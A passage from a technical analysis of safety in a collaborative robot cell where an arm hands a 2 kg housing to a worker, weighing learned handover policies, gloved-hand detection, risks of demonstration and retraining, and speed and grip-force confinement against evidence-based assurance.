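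In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, this approach succeeded in 97.5% of handovers, over 30% better than two common release rules. In the housing cell, the same rate would mean 48 unsuccessful handovers a day, though in some of them the gripper would fail to let go, which is the safer error. A strong sideways push can also mislead the model. The integrator should therefore add a ledge under the handover point, require safety shoes, and choose a gripper that stays closed if the power fails.

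*Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a learned policy uses fingertip sensors to help distinguish a person's pull from movement caused by the robot's own yielding. This may make handovers smoother, but it leaves the policy to decide when to release the object, which is harder to assure than a separate release rule. A wrong decision could drop 2 kg on someone's foot.

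A policy that relies on cameras may fail to distinguish grey gloves from the grey metal beside them. *The Collection of a Human Robot Collaboration Dataset for Cooperative Assembly* (Sharma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one detector trained on gloved hands had an overlap score of 0.80 on gloves and 0.57 on bare hands. Jalayer and colleagues found the reverse problem in a detector trained without gloves, which fell from 0.36 on bare hands to 0.18 on gloved ones. Another, whose training images included gloves, fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Some of the detectors labelled hands as background with high confidence, so a monitor that looks for signs of uncertainty could miss the error. Others mistook the wooden handle of a hammer for a hand.

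Live handovers have similar problems. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) reports 85 handovers to people. Seven failed, two of them because the robot wrongly estimated the hand's pose. Four more wrong estimates did not cause a failure, so a factory that counted only failures would have missed most of these errors.

Some safeguards don't depend on recognition. If the friction coefficient between gripper and housing is 0.3, two fingers can hold the 2 kg part by squeezing with 33 N each. A gripper limited to 100 N would hold it with a threefold margin and stay below the 140 N limit for a trapped hand, provided the fingertips are wide enough to meet the pressure limit as well. The worker could pull free with about 60 N. A safety function could also allow the gripper to close only inside the bin area, where a reaching hand triggers the stop.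 This would still leave a gap for tasks in which the gripper has to close near the worker.

### Hazards of teaching and retraining

Recording a handover by hand guiding puts two people within reach of a powered arm, one to move it and one to receive the part. At 30 seconds each, 500 demonstrations take more than four hours. Separation monitoring can't protect someone who is holding the arm, so the demonstrator relies on a speed limit and a switch that stops the arm when they let go. The receiver normally has no such switch and should have one. Replacing the receiver's hand with a dummy would be safer still, but a dummy doesn't move like a real hand.

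Demonstrators can also stay away from the robot altogether. *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people do the task with their own hands while a camera records what they see, and software converts the recording into training data for a gripper. In a test with three adults and one simple task, policies trained this way succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% when the same people steered the robot with a SpaceMouse and 12.2% when they used a virtual-reality headset. Three people are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that keeping the demonstrator out of the robot's reach need not reduce performance.

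The first run of the new policy is still a hazard, because a safe demonstration doesn't show that the learned movement is safe. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because the two gripped the pendulum differently.

Policies also copy poor demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes recordings by ordinary users as full of corrections, oscillations and abrupt adjustments, and ranks them by smoothness. Studies differ on how much such sorting helps. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that filtering out low-quality demonstrations, such as failed attempts, significantly improved policies. *CuraEval* (2026) compared selections from the recordings of operators with different skill levels and found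 none significantly better than using all the data. Both findings could hold if failed runs do harm but awkward successful ones still contain useful variety, including recoveries from mistakes. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that scores based only on the robot's actions miss the structural defects that make policies worse.

The engineers should check every recording for the distance to the receiver's body, the speed near the hand and the moment of release, and reject those that break the cell's limits. Smoothness is the wrong test for safety because a demonstrator could score well while swinging the housing just past the receiver's chin. The engineers can't leave these checks to the demonstrator's judgement. Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*, point out that non-experts have difficulty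 telling what a robot has learned from them. They proposed an experiment on whether explaining the learning process would help, but reported no results.

Retraining the policy can invalidate parts of an approved safety case, and factories may not notice. *Working safely with collaborative robots* (Amin, Cockburn and colleagues, 2022), which drew on a literature review and interviews, found that companies were inconsistent in assessing and testing new tasks, work settings and grippers. Retraining is even easier to overlook because it changes none of the visible equipment. One remedy is to mark every claim in the safety case that depends on the policy version. In the housing cell, claims about the orientation of the housing and the rate of snags would be marked, while those about the speed limit and the restart interlock would not. After each retraining, the engineers could then repeat only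 the tests for the marked claims, using hand positions and gloves that the training team has not seen.

### A verified envelope or evidence about the policy

There are two broad ways to argue that the cell is safe. The first is to treat the policy as untrusted and use conventional safety functions to keep it within set limits. The second is to gather evidence that the policy itself behaves well.

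Confinement slows the cell and rules out some tasks. With the slow final approach, the cell would deliver about 165 fewer housings a day. In one of Sharma's experiments, the participant handed a screwdriver back to the robot. The housing arm could not take back a faulty part this way if its gripper is allowed to close only inside the bin area.

A safety filter can also make the policy worse at completing its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle in the path of a Franka arm and tested two vision-language-action models on two tasks, with 20 runs per combination. Without a safety filter, policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every run. Adding the filter prevented all collisions, but the robot completed the task in only 5–40% of runs. Training on demonstrations that took several routes raised the completion rate to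 65–90%, because the policy could continue the task after the filter had diverted the arm.

Without the filter, the policies with varied training collided in 20–35% of runs with familiar obstacles and in 50–65% with unfamiliar ones. Better demonstrations therefore reduced the filter's drawbacks but could not replace it. The filter was not strictly a verified envelope, because it found the obstacle with a learned image-recognition model and would not protect a hand that the model failed to detect.

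Evidence about the policy could justify restoring some of the lost speed. If the integrator could establish that the policy never brings the housing down on a trapped hand, the arm could approach at its normal 1 m/s. But at 120 handovers an hour, the upper limit on the dangerous failure rate for PL d corresponds to one dangerous error in 120 million handovers. A run of 300 trials without such an error rules out only rates above 1%.

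*TAIL-Safe* (2026) offers a more modest version of this position. It uses the training data to estimate the region in which a policy can succeed, and guides the robot back there when it strays. Ahmed and colleagues likewise argue that a robot should often decline to run a policy, and accept a poor score, when nobody can guarantee its safety. Refusing to run is sensible, but both methods mainly assess task success, and a policy can succeed at its task and still be unsafe. In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* (2023), a new policy for taking objects from people succeeded more often than an earlier one, but the six users rated it as more likely to pinch their hands.

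Confinement handles the gloved-hand hazard better than the evidence-based approach. Its limits on grip force and closing area work with any glove, including one that the factory buys next year. The evidence-based approach would have to show that the policy recognises hands in all relevant conditions. Six types of glove, five lighting conditions, eight hand positions, four states of the bin and three housings make 2,880 combinations, and 500 demonstrations can cover at most 17% of them. Running 300 trials of each combination would take 7,200 hours, or 1.8 years of the cell's production, and a new glove would add 480 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete data are impossible for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify what is missing and explain why it doesn't matter. That would be hard to explain for a robot that takes parts back from the worker.

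Neither limiting the arm's speed nor gathering evidence about the policy is enough to control the risk from the sharp edge. A speed low enough to protect a trapped hand would use up nearly the whole cycle. The policy might nearly always present the blunt side, but 300 handovers without an exposed edge would still be compatible with 19 exposed edges a day. If the manufacturer can't round or cover the edge, the arm should put the housing down on the bench and move away before the worker picks it up.
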